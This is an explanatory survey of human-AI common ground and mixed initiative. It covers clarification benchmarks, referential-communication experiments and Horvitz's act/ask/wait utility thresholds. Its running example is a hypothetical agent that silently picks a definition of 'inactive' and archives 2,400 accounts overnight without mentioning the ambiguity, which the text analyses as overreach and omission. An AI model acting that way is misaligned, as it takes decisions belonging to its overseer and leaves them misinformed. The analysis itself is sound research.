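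Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, compared with 33% for choosing at random. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and 2% of those that did. A program that never asked a question would score about the same overall. Random choice scores higher only because it asks a question two-thirds of the time, which would irritate most users.

When the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to ask a question whenever a forecaster predicted the need for one, it scored 54%. A similar forecaster had selected the test messages, which probably inflates this result, but even a small model could evidently ask when prompted. All these models are now old. RIFTS also scores one reply in a chat, where a wrong guess usually means the user has to send another message, whereas an agent's wrong guess can change a database.

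### A puzzle for a person and a model

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a single experiment that collected all three kinds of evidence. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 by text chat. In each pair, a helper saw a finished pattern of four pieces and told a worker how to build it from a set of 24, many of them similar. The person was the helper in half of the pairs and the worker in the other half. In half of the pairs, the helper received a snapshot of the worker's progress whenever the worker sent a message. After a practice round, each pair did four puzzles that used the same pieces in new arrangements.

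Pairs with a shared view produced more exact solutions (χ² = 11.57, p < 0.001), as pairs of people had in earlier experiments. But accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition, even though the pieces were the same each time. The total number of words did not differ reliably between the conditions (p = 0.65), whereas pairs of people usually talk more when they lose the shared view. With only 20 people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

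Human helpers used fewer words from one puzzle to the next when they had a shared view, while GPT-4.1 did so only when it didn't have one. The GPT-4.1 result is borderline, since the reported F(1, 28) = 3.91 corresponds to a p of about 0.06 rather than the stated p < 0.05. Poelitz and colleagues attribute the model's drop in words to it doing less to establish understanding, not to greater efficiency.

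People and GPT-4.1 showed little sign of developing a shared vocabulary. Most phrases for the pieces came only from GPT-4.1, and the number that both parties used fell over time. The model kept using long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", while people switched to shorter ones such as "the checkerboard". These differences did not necessarily cause confusion, because both phrases can refer to the same piece.

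People did adopt one kind of expression from the model. The software required GPT-4.1 to move pieces by identifier, so the model mentioned numbers like "ID 10" in its messages, and some people began giving instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This is convergence, but only the people adapted, and they had to remember or look up which number went with which piece. The model kept using full descriptions alongside the numbers.

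The grounding acts, which GPT-5.2 labelled, are the hardest results to interpret. With a shared view, workers asked for clarification less often as the puzzles went on, which normally suggests growing understanding, but helpers kept making repairs at a high rate. In one case, a person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction for the same piece in the next puzzle. A helper who can see each mistake can fix it without reaching a lasting agreement with the worker, so success with a shared view is weaker evidence of common ground than it seems.

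When pairs had no shared view, human helpers made fewer repairs and the model asked fewer clarification questions, but the pairs got more puzzles wrong. When one human worker asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the worker's progress and went on to the next piece. The researchers speculate that people stopped asking because the model did not build on their questions. An evaluator who saw only the counts of repairs and questions could have concluded that the less successful pairs understood each other better.

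The study did not test pairs of people on the same puzzles through the same chat window. It compared its results with older experiments, many of which used speech, so some of the differences may come from typing rather than from the model.

### Tests with newer models

Other researchers have since tested successors to GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 in a version of the tangram task. Partners took turns describing a figure for the other to pick out of ten, and went through the same ten figures five times.

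| Pair | Correct choices, first to last round | Words per description, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | Down to about 30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 learned to understand each other's descriptions but barely shortened them. An evaluator who measured common ground by how much messages shortened would have missed this. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 did worst. People mostly compared the figures to something familiar, like a dancer, while GPT-5 more often described their geometry.

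Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. The messages became about as short as those between people, and accuracy improved slightly. However, human-model pairs still made more mistakes than pairs of people and reused fewer words.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let partners talk freely while they put pictures of baskets in order over four rounds. (An LVLM is a large vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.) Accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% for pairs of people. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by an average of about 15 percentage points a round. For pairs of GPT-5.2 models, accuracy also fell, from 92% to 77%.

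These model pairs would have done well on the other two kinds of evidence. They confirmed constantly, often by repeating a whole description back, and at least 60% of the words in each description came from the previous round, compared with just over 50% for pairs of people. The fall in accuracy is also an imperfect measure of common ground, because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order and ran with its reasoning switched off. In a few extra runs with reasoning on, at most two per setting, model pairs were 92% or 100% accurate in the last round.

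The results of the two experiments seemed to conflict on whether models can establish common ground with each other. Researchers from both teams jointly investigated why in Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*. They ran 40 sessions between identical models, each using one of two prompts. When prompted only to be informative but concise, the models were accurate but wordy. When explicitly instructed to shorten its descriptions, GPT-5.5 used about 76% fewer words. By the last round it reused all of its earlier wording, with an accuracy of 97.5%. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole effect.

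Convergence is therefore poor evidence when someone has told the model to converge. People shorten their descriptions to save effort, but a model has no such effort to save. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trains models to form shared expressions, and notes that they learn the pattern from human data without any awareness of the effort behind it. The trained models improved but still fell short of people.

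### What agents do with other agents

In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated teams made up only of AI agents, which let them vary the working conditions. They limited how much or how often agents could write, and changed team size and what agents could see of each other's work. The four tasks were trading shapes, investing money privately or in a common pool, combining scattered facts to choose a candidate, and guiding a partner along a route on a map.

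The clearest effect came from letting the agents that gave directions see their partner's drawing on the map, which raised GPT-5.5's route accuracy from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The paper gives two conflicting accounts of what these agents could see in the baseline, but the results make sense only if they could not see the drawing. This access did not help every model, and one version of Qwen3.6 did worse with it.

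Chen and colleagues also report that restricting messages made agents cooperate less, with a drop in the investment task for all four models, but their results are more mixed. Two of the models hadn't cooperated at all in the standard version, so their cooperation couldn't drop, and Qwen3.6 cooperated more under the restriction when its prompt included advice from theories of teamwork. Several results also seem to come from very few runs.

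After every action, the researchers asked each agent separately about the situation, its partners' intentions and its own plan. Agents' confidence in their shared understanding was almost useless as a measure of it. On the map task, Llama 4 agents reported a confidence of 0.95 while their route accuracy was 0.05. The researchers also scored how similar the agents' answers were, and in three of the four tasks the answers about partners' intentions were the least alike. Even real agreement did not guarantee cooperation. In the investment game, agents in larger teams gave more similar answers partly because they had all recognised that keeping their money was safer.

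CollabSim cannot show how people would respond to any of these conditions. Its agents answer every message they are asked to, while a developer may skim a long one, forget it by the afternoon or stop asking questions after a few bad replies. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the success of two copies of GPT-5 poorly predicted how well a person and GPT-5 would do together.

### Asking each party separately

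Asking the parties the same questions separately also works when one of them is a person. Before the agent changes anything, the evaluator asks the developer and the agent what the goal is, what limits apply and what the agent will do next. Neither sees the other's answers. The evaluator should question a copy of the agent's session so the questions don't change the real agent's plan.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, provide a way to sort the mismatches. They compared records of what two team members believed, inferred from transcripts, with records made using video of the task, and found contradictions, omissions, unsupported beliefs and false beliefs. Adapted to the clean-up, an illustrative result might be:

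| Question | Developer | Agent | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Archive accounts with no login for a year | Archive accounts with no purchase for a year | Contradiction |
| Limits | Delete nothing, and keep accounts with unpaid invoices | Delete nothing | Omission |
| Limits | No deadline | Finish before midnight | Unsupported belief, if nobody mentioned a deadline |
| Next step | Archive accounts, which we can undo | Archive accounts, which we can undo | False belief, if archiving erases saved payment cards |

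In the last row, the two agree but are both wrong, so the evaluator has to check their answers against the system as well as against each other.

Automatic comparison can easily fail at this. CollabSim used a language model's representations of the answers to score how similar they were in meaning, but the two goals in the first row differ by one word and would probably score as nearly identical. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz had language models look for mismatches. When they checked the results for one dialogue by hand, between 52% and 88% of the reported mismatches were correct, depending on the model and the records. Comparing the results of acting on each answer is safer. In the earlier illustration, the two definitions together select 2,800 accounts, but only 1,100 of those (39%) meet both definitions.

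The evaluator can also ask both parties to classify a few real customers. As with the unread definition, the evaluator has to choose customers that the two definitions classify differently. If the shop has 20,000 customers, the definitions agree on 18,300 of them, so ten customers chosen at random would reveal no disagreement about 41% of the time.

Matching answers don't show that each party believes the meaning is shared. Asking each one what the other thinks "inactive" means can test this. A developer who answers "I never told it" has noticed that they never agreed on a meaning, even if the agent also happened to define "inactive" by logins.

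Like the questions that test situation awareness, the check can change what it measures, because the developer may not have had a definition until someone asked for one. An evaluator can limit this by questioning only some developers before the work and comparing their results with the others'. The agent's answer may also differ from what it then does, so the evaluator should compare that answer with the query the agent runs.

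### Form and understanding

An agent that writes "Just to confirm, you mean accounts with no recent logins?" has produced the form of a grounding act, whether or not it understands anything. Shaikh and colleagues state that their use of grounding terms does not imply genuine understanding in models, and Poelitz and colleagues point out that repeated wording can resemble grounding even when there is no shared plan or goal.

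For a single finished job, the evaluator can often ignore the question. If the agent asked about logins, received a clear answer and used it in the query, the exchange succeeded.

The distinction matters more when the evaluator wants to predict how the agent will handle other jobs. An agent that confirms everything because it was prompted to will confirm the definition of "inactive", but it will also confirm many things that were never in doubt, and it may not notice when a new requirement changes the definition. Two comparisons help to tell such an agent from one that asks based on what it needs to know. The evaluator can give the agent a clear and an ambiguous version of the same request and see whether it asks more about the ambiguous one, though this doesn't show whether each question is worth the interruption. The evaluator can also correct the agent once and see whether the correction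 carries over to the next job. GPT-4.1 did not carry over such a correction and had to be told twice to rotate the same piece.

Form also matters because it affects the person. Shaikh and colleagues found that models acknowledge requests more often than people do, and warn that this gives a false sense of understanding. A developer who reads "Got it, I'll clear out the inactive accounts" has a reason to stop checking. An evaluator should give no credit for an acknowledgement that fits either definition, and should count it against the agent if the developer relied on it and the agent chose the wrong accounts.

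## Initiative in shared work

Carbonell's 1970 program SCHOLAR taught geography and could both ask and answer questions. Its entry for Chile listed the country's location, capital and regions, with each fact tagged by importance. SCHOLAR kept its facts separate from its teaching procedures, so it could use the fact that Santiago is the capital either to ask a question or to answer one.

*Comparison of Two Teaching Strategies in Computer-Assisted Instruction* (Collins, 1974) reproduces a session in which the program SCHOLAR asks a high-school student for the capital of Chile. Instead of answering, the student asks for some cities in Chile. SCHOLAR lists eight, starting with Santiago, and invites the student to answer its question or ask another. The student types "Santiago". The dialogue was mixed-initiative because the student could depart from the program's planned next step, and the program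 could then return to its own question.

Sharing the initiative did not clearly improve learning. Collins ran three experiments, each with eight students, comparing this tutorial style with one that presented a block of facts and then tested students on them. Students learned more from the tutorial style in the first two experiments. The second encouraged them to ask questions, which seemed to help those who wanted something clarified but to hurt others, who went off on their own and often missed the most important facts. In the third, students couldn't ask questions, the block style gained a second pass through the material, and most of the difference disappeared. Collins concluded that the second pass had mattered most and that the option to ask questions had contributed only a little.

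A later result is more favourable but narrower. *Challenges for a mixed initiative spoken dialog system for oral reading tutoring* (1997) describes a tutor that listened to children reading aloud. Decisions about whether a task was complete were better when both tutor and child could take the initiative than when only one could.

### Initiative, authority and autonomy

Initiative is control over what the parties do or discuss next. People easily confuse it with four other things.

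Turn-taking is only the order in which the parties speak or act. An online form that asks for a name, waits, and then asks for an address takes turns with its user but has all the initiative. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* reports that David Novick and Stephen Sutton argued that mixed initiative requires moves the other party did not anticipate, which a fixed sequence of turns does not allow.

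Initiative is separate from authority. An agent without authority to change the database can still take the initiative by asking what "inactive" means, while an agent with permission to archive accounts may wait for the developer to suggest it.

Autonomy also differs from initiative, because an agent that does little without the user can still take the initiative. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar et al., 2025) reviews 90 mixed-initiative systems in which people and software explore data together, and finds that the agents generally have low autonomy.

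Proactivity means starting something without an explicit instruction, usually with a future need in mind. *Position* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) distinguishes between systems that predict a user's needs and mixed-initiative systems, which regulate who contributes, when and how strongly. An agent that drafts next month's code clean-up without being asked is proactive, but the arrangement is mixed-initiative only if the developer can also redirect the agent.

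### Three definitions applied to one exchange

In *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, Walker and Whittaker (1990) treat initiative as control of the conversation and sort utterances into four types. The speaker has control when giving a command, making an assertion that doesn't answer a question, or asking a question that doesn't respond to another question or a command. A prompt, such as "okay", leaves control with the listener.

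Chu-Carroll and Brown (1997), in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, object that this treats two kinds of lead as one. In their example, a student plans to take a course to meet a requirement and asks who teaches it. An adviser who only names the teacher leaves the lead with the student. An adviser who replies that the student lacks a prerequisite takes the dialogue initiative, the lead in establishing what both parties believe. An adviser who also recommends a different course takes the task initiative as well, the lead in deciding what to do.

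In 1999, James Allen published a set of levels that describe how much initiative an arrangement allows, rather than who leads at each turn. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* describes three of these levels. At a basic level, a party can volunteer information. At another, it can open a subdialogue, for example to clear up a misunderstanding. At the most sophisticated level, the parties negotiate who should lead.

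The table below applies the three definitions to an illustrative exchange. It omits the developer's answer to the agent's question because a direct answer does not count as taking the lead under any of the definitions.

| Move | Control of the conversation | Task initiative | Dialogue initiative | Allen's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tells the agent to clear out the inactive accounts | Developer | Developer | Developer | None |
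| The agent asks whether "inactive" refers to logins or purchases | Developer | Developer | Agent | Subdialogue |
| Having learned that it refers to logins, the agent mentions that 400 of the 1,500 accounts have made purchases this year | Agent | Developer | Agent | Unasked report |
| The agent suggests archiving the other 1,100 while the developer takes charge of the 400, and the developer agrees | Agent | Agent | Agent | Negotiation |

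The definitions disagree most about the agent's question. Under Walker and Whittaker's rules, the developer keeps control because the question responds to a command. But Walker and Whittaker also say that someone who starts a clarification has seized control, so two careful annotators could label the question differently. Chu-Carroll and Brown's scheme is more useful for judging delegation because it shows that the agent led the discussion without taking over the decision. Only Allen's levels show that the last move was about who should lead.

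Coders still disagree when initiative is split into task initiative and dialogue initiative. Chu-Carroll and Brown had three people label part of a collection of conversations about planning rail freight. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative, which is low by the usual standards. But one party held the task initiative in about 96% of turns, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. If the coders used the labels in the same proportions, a kappa of 0.57 means they agreed on about 97% of turns. An evaluator should therefore check whether coders agree on the few turns where the lead changes, since they will agree on most of the others anyway.

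All three definitions were designed for conversation. If the agent now archives all 1,500 accounts without writing anything, there is no utterance to label, although this is the most important move in the session. Evaluators of agents therefore have to label actions as well as messages.

### Direct manipulation or agents

In 1997, Shneiderman and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated whether people should operate software themselves or have agents act for them. Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, in which people see the objects they are working on, act on them by pointing and dragging, see the effect at once and can undo it. He argued that this makes software predictable and leaves people in control of the result and responsible for it, and that an agent that guesses what they want could undermine that predictability, control and responsibility.

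Maes replied that people had too much information and too many tasks to handle alone, and that many computer users had little training. An agent that learned someone's habits could take over some of the work, even when that person was not at the screen. She did not want to abolish direct manipulation, and she accepted that people must be able to understand and keep control of their agents.

With direct manipulation, the developer might find the inactive accounts by moving one slider for the last login and another for the last purchase, and the list would change as they moved. The developer would see that there were two criteria, but only because the designer had provided both sliders. An agent could find inactive accounts every month without anyone remembering to look, but it could also choose a criterion that the developer never sees. Shneiderman's argument is stronger for choosing the accounts,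 and Maes's is stronger for the repetitive work that follows.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, tried to combine the two approaches. He did not want engineers to use complex reasoning to patch a badly designed interface, or to give up automation that could save people a lot of effort. His twelve principles address three broad problems:

- **When to step in.** Automation should offer a real advantage over doing the job by hand. The system should allow for its uncertainty about the person's goal, weigh the costs and benefits of acting, and consider whether the person is busy.
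- **How to limit the harm from a wrong guess.** The system should ask about important uncertainties, do less when it is less sure, and make mistakes cheap. People should be able to start it, stop it and refine its results easily.
- **How to behave over time.** The system should be polite, remember recent interactions and keep learning what the person needs.

Horvitz demonstrated the principles with LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether to help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on which had the highest expected value. If it could not work out the day, it showed the most relevant week instead of guessing. The person could then finish the work by direct manipulation, correcting the entry and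 saving it in the usual way.

This compromise works well for calendars because correcting a wrong guess takes only a few clicks. It does not justify guessing when the next step is to delete 2,400 accounts. The advice to do less under uncertainty applies better to deletions. An agent unsure which definition to use could prepare only the 1,100 accounts that meet both and leave the other 1,700 to the developer.

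LookOut also had an easier kind of uncertainty, because it had to infer whether someone wanted a calendar service whose purpose was already clear. The shop's agent knows that the developer wants a clean-up but not what the clean-up should include. Kaur and colleagues argue that mixed-initiative systems typically manage moves within a given task and rarely question whether the task itself is incomplete. An agent can be very confident about which accounts have no recent purchases without considering that purchases may be the wrong criterion.

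### Changing the limits during the work

Adjustable autonomy changes the division of authority during the work. In mixed initiative, the lead can move back and forth while each party's permissions stay the same. Suppose the agent may archive accounts only with approval. It can suggest a batch, the developer can choose a different one, and the agent can object, all without any change in authority. If the developer then says, "You can archive batches of up to 100 without asking me", the agent's authority has changed.

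Giving an agent more authority does not necessarily change who leads, because the agent might still wait for instructions. An agent can also take the initiative by proposing the change itself, for example by asking whether it may handle routine batches alone. It gains that authority only if the developer agrees.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, separates revoking an agent's mandate (its authority to act for someone) from shutting it down. The developer could therefore withdraw permission to archive anything but keep the agent running to report what it has already done. The agent would have less authority but could still take the initiative by pointing out a problem.

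Authority can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it, for example when software treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference. An evaluator should therefore log changes in permission separately from changes in who leads, and record who made each change.

### The overnight clean-up

Suppose the developer asks the agent to have the inactive accounts gone by morning, then goes home. At one in the morning, the agent lists the accounts with no recent logins and the accounts with no recent purchases, and finds that the two lists differ. The task is ill-posed because the instruction does not determine which list is right. The agent chooses the list based on purchases, archives 2,400 accounts and reports this in the morning.

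Under Walker and Whittaker's rules, the developer had control all night because nobody wrote anything after the command, but this poorly describes who was running the clean-up. If actions count as well as words, the agent had the task initiative from the moment it chose a criterion. It could also have taken the dialogue initiative by leaving a question, but it did not.

A developer who sets a deadline and goes home must expect the agent to make some decisions alone, since an agent that stopped at every gap in its instructions would be useless overnight. This justifies choosing a batch size or retrying a failed query. It is a much weaker justification for choosing the definition of "inactive", which determines which customers lose their accounts. The developer had not noticed that the definition was open, so they can hardly have meant to delegate it, and the agent's write access does not amount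 to permission.

Kaur and colleagues borrow a model from research on organisations that helps locate the limit of initiative. It describes a core of prescribed duties, surrounded by a zone in which initiative is welcome because people can still correct mistakes. Beyond that zone, initiative becomes overreach. Preparing both lists is clearly inside the zone, while deleting all 2,400 accounts would be overreach. Archiving them is doubtful even though the developer can restore them, because some of the 1,300 customers who still log in might try to do so before morning.

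The answer changes if the developer wrote, "Use your judgement about what counts as inactive." The agent then had authority to choose, so a bad choice would be poor judgement rather than overreach. The evaluator would also have to ask whether the developer should have delegated that choice.

The agent's failure to mention the ambiguity is a separate fault. Walker and Whittaker propose that people in a shared task interrupt when an instruction is ambiguous or a plan won't work, so if they don't interrupt, they signal that they see no problem. A developer who finds no question in the morning has reason to think the request was clear. Even if the agent had the authority to choose a definition, it should say prominently that it found two and which one it used.

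An agent that never noticed the second definition would archive the same accounts, but its fault would be inadequate checking, not knowingly making the developer's decision. A log can sometimes show which happened. An agent that counted the accounts both ways before archiving them had the information to see the difference, whereas one that queried only purchases may never have come across it.

### What to count in a log

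Four kinds of event cover most changes in who leads:

| Event | What to count | For the inactive accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes | Each new action, criterion or question, and who introduced it | The agent suggests going by purchases, or simply runs a query that does |
| Redirects | Each change to the goal, criterion or next step | The developer changes the criterion to logins |
| Stops | Each halt, who caused it and why | The agent pauses because the two lists differ |
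| Resumes | Who restarts the work, and whether anyone dealt with the reason for stopping | The agent continues after an answer, or after an hour without one |

If an agent runs a query without discussing it, that should count as both proposing and deciding. Otherwise, an agent that explains its plans would appear to take more initiative than one that acts silently. A developer's "okay" should not count as a proposal.

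Research on human conversations gives little support for summarising such a log as each party's share of the initiative and treating an even split as a sign of good teamwork. In Walker and Whittaker's data, experts controlled 60% of turns on a radio programme about money and 51% on a software helpline, but instructors teaching apprentices to assemble a water pump controlled 91%. This difference makes sense because callers had to describe their own problems, while the instructors already knew how to build the pump. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021) notes that the sample was only 24 transcripts, but Chu-Carroll and Brown found even larger differences. The expert held the task initiative in 4% of turns in one set of planning dialogues, 58% in airline bookings and 100% in an instruction-giving task.

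The overall share of control can also hide the most important moments. In the pump dialogues, apprentices rarely had control, yet they made 73% of the interruptions, often because a part did not fit, which the instructors could not know unless the apprentices told them. Walker and Whittaker add that the instructors saw little reason to invite contributions, so the apprentices had to interrupt. Likewise, a developer may keep interrupting an agent because it never pauses for comments.

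Suppose two sessions each contain 40 proposals and redirections. In the worse session, the developer and the agent make 20 each, but the developer's are all about file names and report formats, and the agent chooses the definition of "inactive". In the better session, the agent makes 38, and the developer uses the other two to choose the definition and rule out deletion.

A better measure counts how often, in decisions that needed information only one party had, that party took the lead before anyone acted. The developer should lead on what "inactive" means, while the agent should speak up when it finds 400 customers who buy without logging in. The evaluator has to identify these decisions from the task as well as the log, because a choice that neither party noticed may not appear in the log. For some questions, such as whether archiving an account cancels its renewal, the right person to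 ask may be the billing manager, who took no part in the session.

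## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

During the overnight clean-up, the agent could have acted, asked or waited. Horvitz proposed a rule for choosing among these options. The system estimates the probability that the user has a particular goal, calculates the expected utility of each option, and picks the option with the highest. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

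### Two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the user has the goal G, given what the system has observed. Each option has one utility, u, if the user has the goal and another if not:

EU(act) = p × u(act, G) + (1 − p) × u(act, not G)

EU(ask) = p × u(ask, G) + (1 − p) × u(ask, not G)

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, G) + (1 − p) × u(wait, not G)

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against p. Waiting is usually best when p is low, and acting when p is high. Asking can be best in between, because an unwanted question does less harm than an unwanted action, and asking about a wanted action only delays it.

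A threshold probability is the value of p at which two options have equal expected utility. Setting EU(ask) equal to EU(wait) gives the lower threshold, and setting EU(act) equal to EU(ask) gives the upper one. The upper threshold works out as

p = S/(S + L)

where S = u(ask, not G) − u(act, not G) is what a question saves if the user doesn't want the action, and L = u(act, G) − u(ask, G) is what it loses if they do. The more harm a question could prevent, the surer the system has to be before it acts without one. If the lower threshold comes out above the upper one, asking is never the best option.

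The thresholds change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold is lower when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

### LookOut

LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling assistant, estimated p with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that learns how strongly each feature of a text counts for or against a category. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then kept learning from the user, storing a message as another relevant example if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

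The even split in the training messages could have distorted the classifier's probabilities. If only one in ten of a user's real messages concerned scheduling, a message rated 0.9 would have a true probability of about 0.5, unless later learning or another correction accounted for the difference.

A system can guess correctly that a user wants help and still offer it at a bad time. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. The time increased with the length of the message, slowly for short and long messages and quickly for those in between. LookOut therefore waited before offering help. The default wait was based on these studies, but LookOut could also learn an individual user's pattern.

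If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while and did nothing. It left the question up for longer when p, its estimate of the probability that the user wanted its help, was higher, or when its microphone picked up a "hmm". By contrast, an agent that asks "Delete 2,400 accounts?" and goes ahead after an hour without a reply treats silence as approval.

LookOut users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz describes the design in detail but reports no test of whether LookOut saved people time or interrupted them less.

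### Deleting the selected accounts

Suppose the agent has selected some accounts and is considering deleting them permanently. The goal is present if the developer wants exactly those accounts permanently deleted. The utilities below are illustrative.

| Option | Developer wants the deletion | Developer doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.8 |

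Waiting when the developer doesn't want the deletion scores 0.8 instead of 1 because the clean-up they did want is still undone. A developer who considers the question will give the right answer, so asking leads to the better of the other two outcomes, less 0.1 for the interruption. The expected utilities are:

EU(delete) = p

EU(ask) = 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p

EU(wait) = 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.4p

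Asking and waiting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.4p, so p = 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17. Deleting and asking are equally good when p = 0.7 + 0.2p, so p = 0.7/0.8 ≈ 0.88. The agent should ask if p is between these values.

An agent that is 90% sure would therefore delete the accounts without asking, although it would be wrong one time in ten. It would do so because the table makes a wrongful deletion only 0.8 worse than waiting, which is far too little for the permanent loss of customers. If we set the utility of a wrongful deletion to −4 instead, EU(delete) becomes p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4. The upper threshold is then the value of p at which 5p − 4 = 0.7 + 0.2p, which is 4.7/4.8 ≈ 0.98. The lower threshold stays at 0.17 because it doesn't involve deleting.

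Now suppose that the developer says yes by reflex in 30% of the cases where they don't want the deletion. Each of these cases also ends in a wrongful deletion worth −4. When the goal is absent, asking is now worth

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.71

so EU(ask) = 0.9p − 0.71(1 − p) = −0.71 + 1.61p. This equals EU(wait) at p = 1.51/2.01 ≈ 0.75 and EU(delete) at p = 3.29/3.39 ≈ 0.97.

| Case | Ask if p is between |
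|---|---|
| Wrongful deletion worth 0 | 0.17 and 0.88 |
| Wrongful deletion worth −4 | 0.17 and 0.98 |
| Worth −4, with 30% reflexive approval | 0.75 and 0.97 |
| Worth −4, with 60% reflexive approval | 0.85 and 0.95 |

A question protects the accounts only if the developer thinks before answering. If the developer approves reflexively 30% of the time, an agent that sees a 50% chance that the developer wants the deletion should leave the accounts alone instead of asking. The 60% row matches the developer in the earlier illustration, who let 12 of 20 faulty actions through. If reflexive approval exceeds about 83%, asking is never the best option.

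The agent can reduce this problem by asking questions that can't be answered with a quick yes. Instead of "Delete 2,400 inactive accounts?", it can ask "Do you mean no logins or no purchases?", so that the user has to specify what "inactive" means.

### What the rule assumes

The rule depends on calibrated probabilities, meaning that things the agent calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration on records of four models working for up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, which is when a clean-up is most likely to reach its irreversible part.

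Lin and colleagues also show that an agent can be calibrated on each step without being calibrated on the whole job. Suppose each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right. Then 36% of runs are free of mistakes if the errors are independent, but 95% are free of mistakes if all the errors fall in the same runs.

High thresholds are also hard to check. To be 95% confident that an agent is right more than 98% of the time when it says "almost certain", an evaluator would have to see it get about 150 such cases right in a row.

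The agent may also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. Suri, Mathur and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the model will predict in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*. If nearly all the model's training examples define "inactive" by purchases, it may write that query with great confidence even if this developer meant something else.

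*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) used the second kind of uncertainty to decide when a small model should hand a decision to a larger one. It measured this uncertainty from the probabilities the small model gave to the words of its chosen action. In simulated household tasks, the best such measure was higher for a wrong step than for a right one about 71% of the time. Handing over about 15% of decisions was enough to match the performance of the large model working alone.

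In one pairing, a small model succeeded in 68.3% of household tasks alone and 80.8% when it deferred its uncertain decisions to GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 77.0% when it deferred decisions at random, with a similar target for the number of handovers. Most of the gain therefore came from letting a better model make some of the decisions, regardless of which ones. A better model would not solve the developer's problem, because it has no more information about what "inactive" means at this shop.

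The rule also assumes that someone knows the utilities. Precise values matter less when the possible harm is great. If a wrongful deletion were worth −40 instead of −4, the upper threshold would rise from 0.979 to 0.998, but few agents can reliably tell those probabilities apart, so in practice an agent would ask before any deletion in either case. Precision matters more for reversible actions. For example, lowering the value of wrongly archiving the accounts from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the upper threshold from 0.5 to 0.67 if the other utilities stay the same.

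The simple form of the rule considers only one goal and one question. The developer's request leaves at least two things unclear, the criterion and the operation, so if the answer to "Delete these accounts?" is "no", the agent has to guess which one it got wrong. If a better question, about logins and purchases, lets the agent do the right job, asking could be worth 0.85 even when the developer doesn't want the deletion, which is more than waiting is worth. There is then no lower threshold below which the agent should wait, and it should ask even if it thinks the developer is very unlikely to want the deletion.

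The value of waiting includes the chance to learn more and step in later, according to *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that can take the initiative. The shop's agent could count the accounts under both definitions before deciding whether to ask. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a small model that can call on a stronger one. It derives a simple threshold that accounts for only one step ahead. Its simulations confirm that this threshold differs from the best one for a whole sequence of decisions, and that the method fails when the model's estimates of its own success are badly calibrated.

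Tang and colleagues define the value of the information in an answer as how much it is expected to improve later decisions, minus the burden of asking. This value can't be positive if no possible answer would change what the agent believes, may do or should do, as when a developer says yes to everything.

### Permission is not a cost

In the calculation with reflexive approval, the upper threshold fell from 0.98 to 0.97 as the developer became less careful, so the agent should delete without asking slightly more often. The arithmetic is correct because asking a careless developer prevents less harm. But a supervisor's carelessness doesn't justify bypassing them if the decision is theirs to make.

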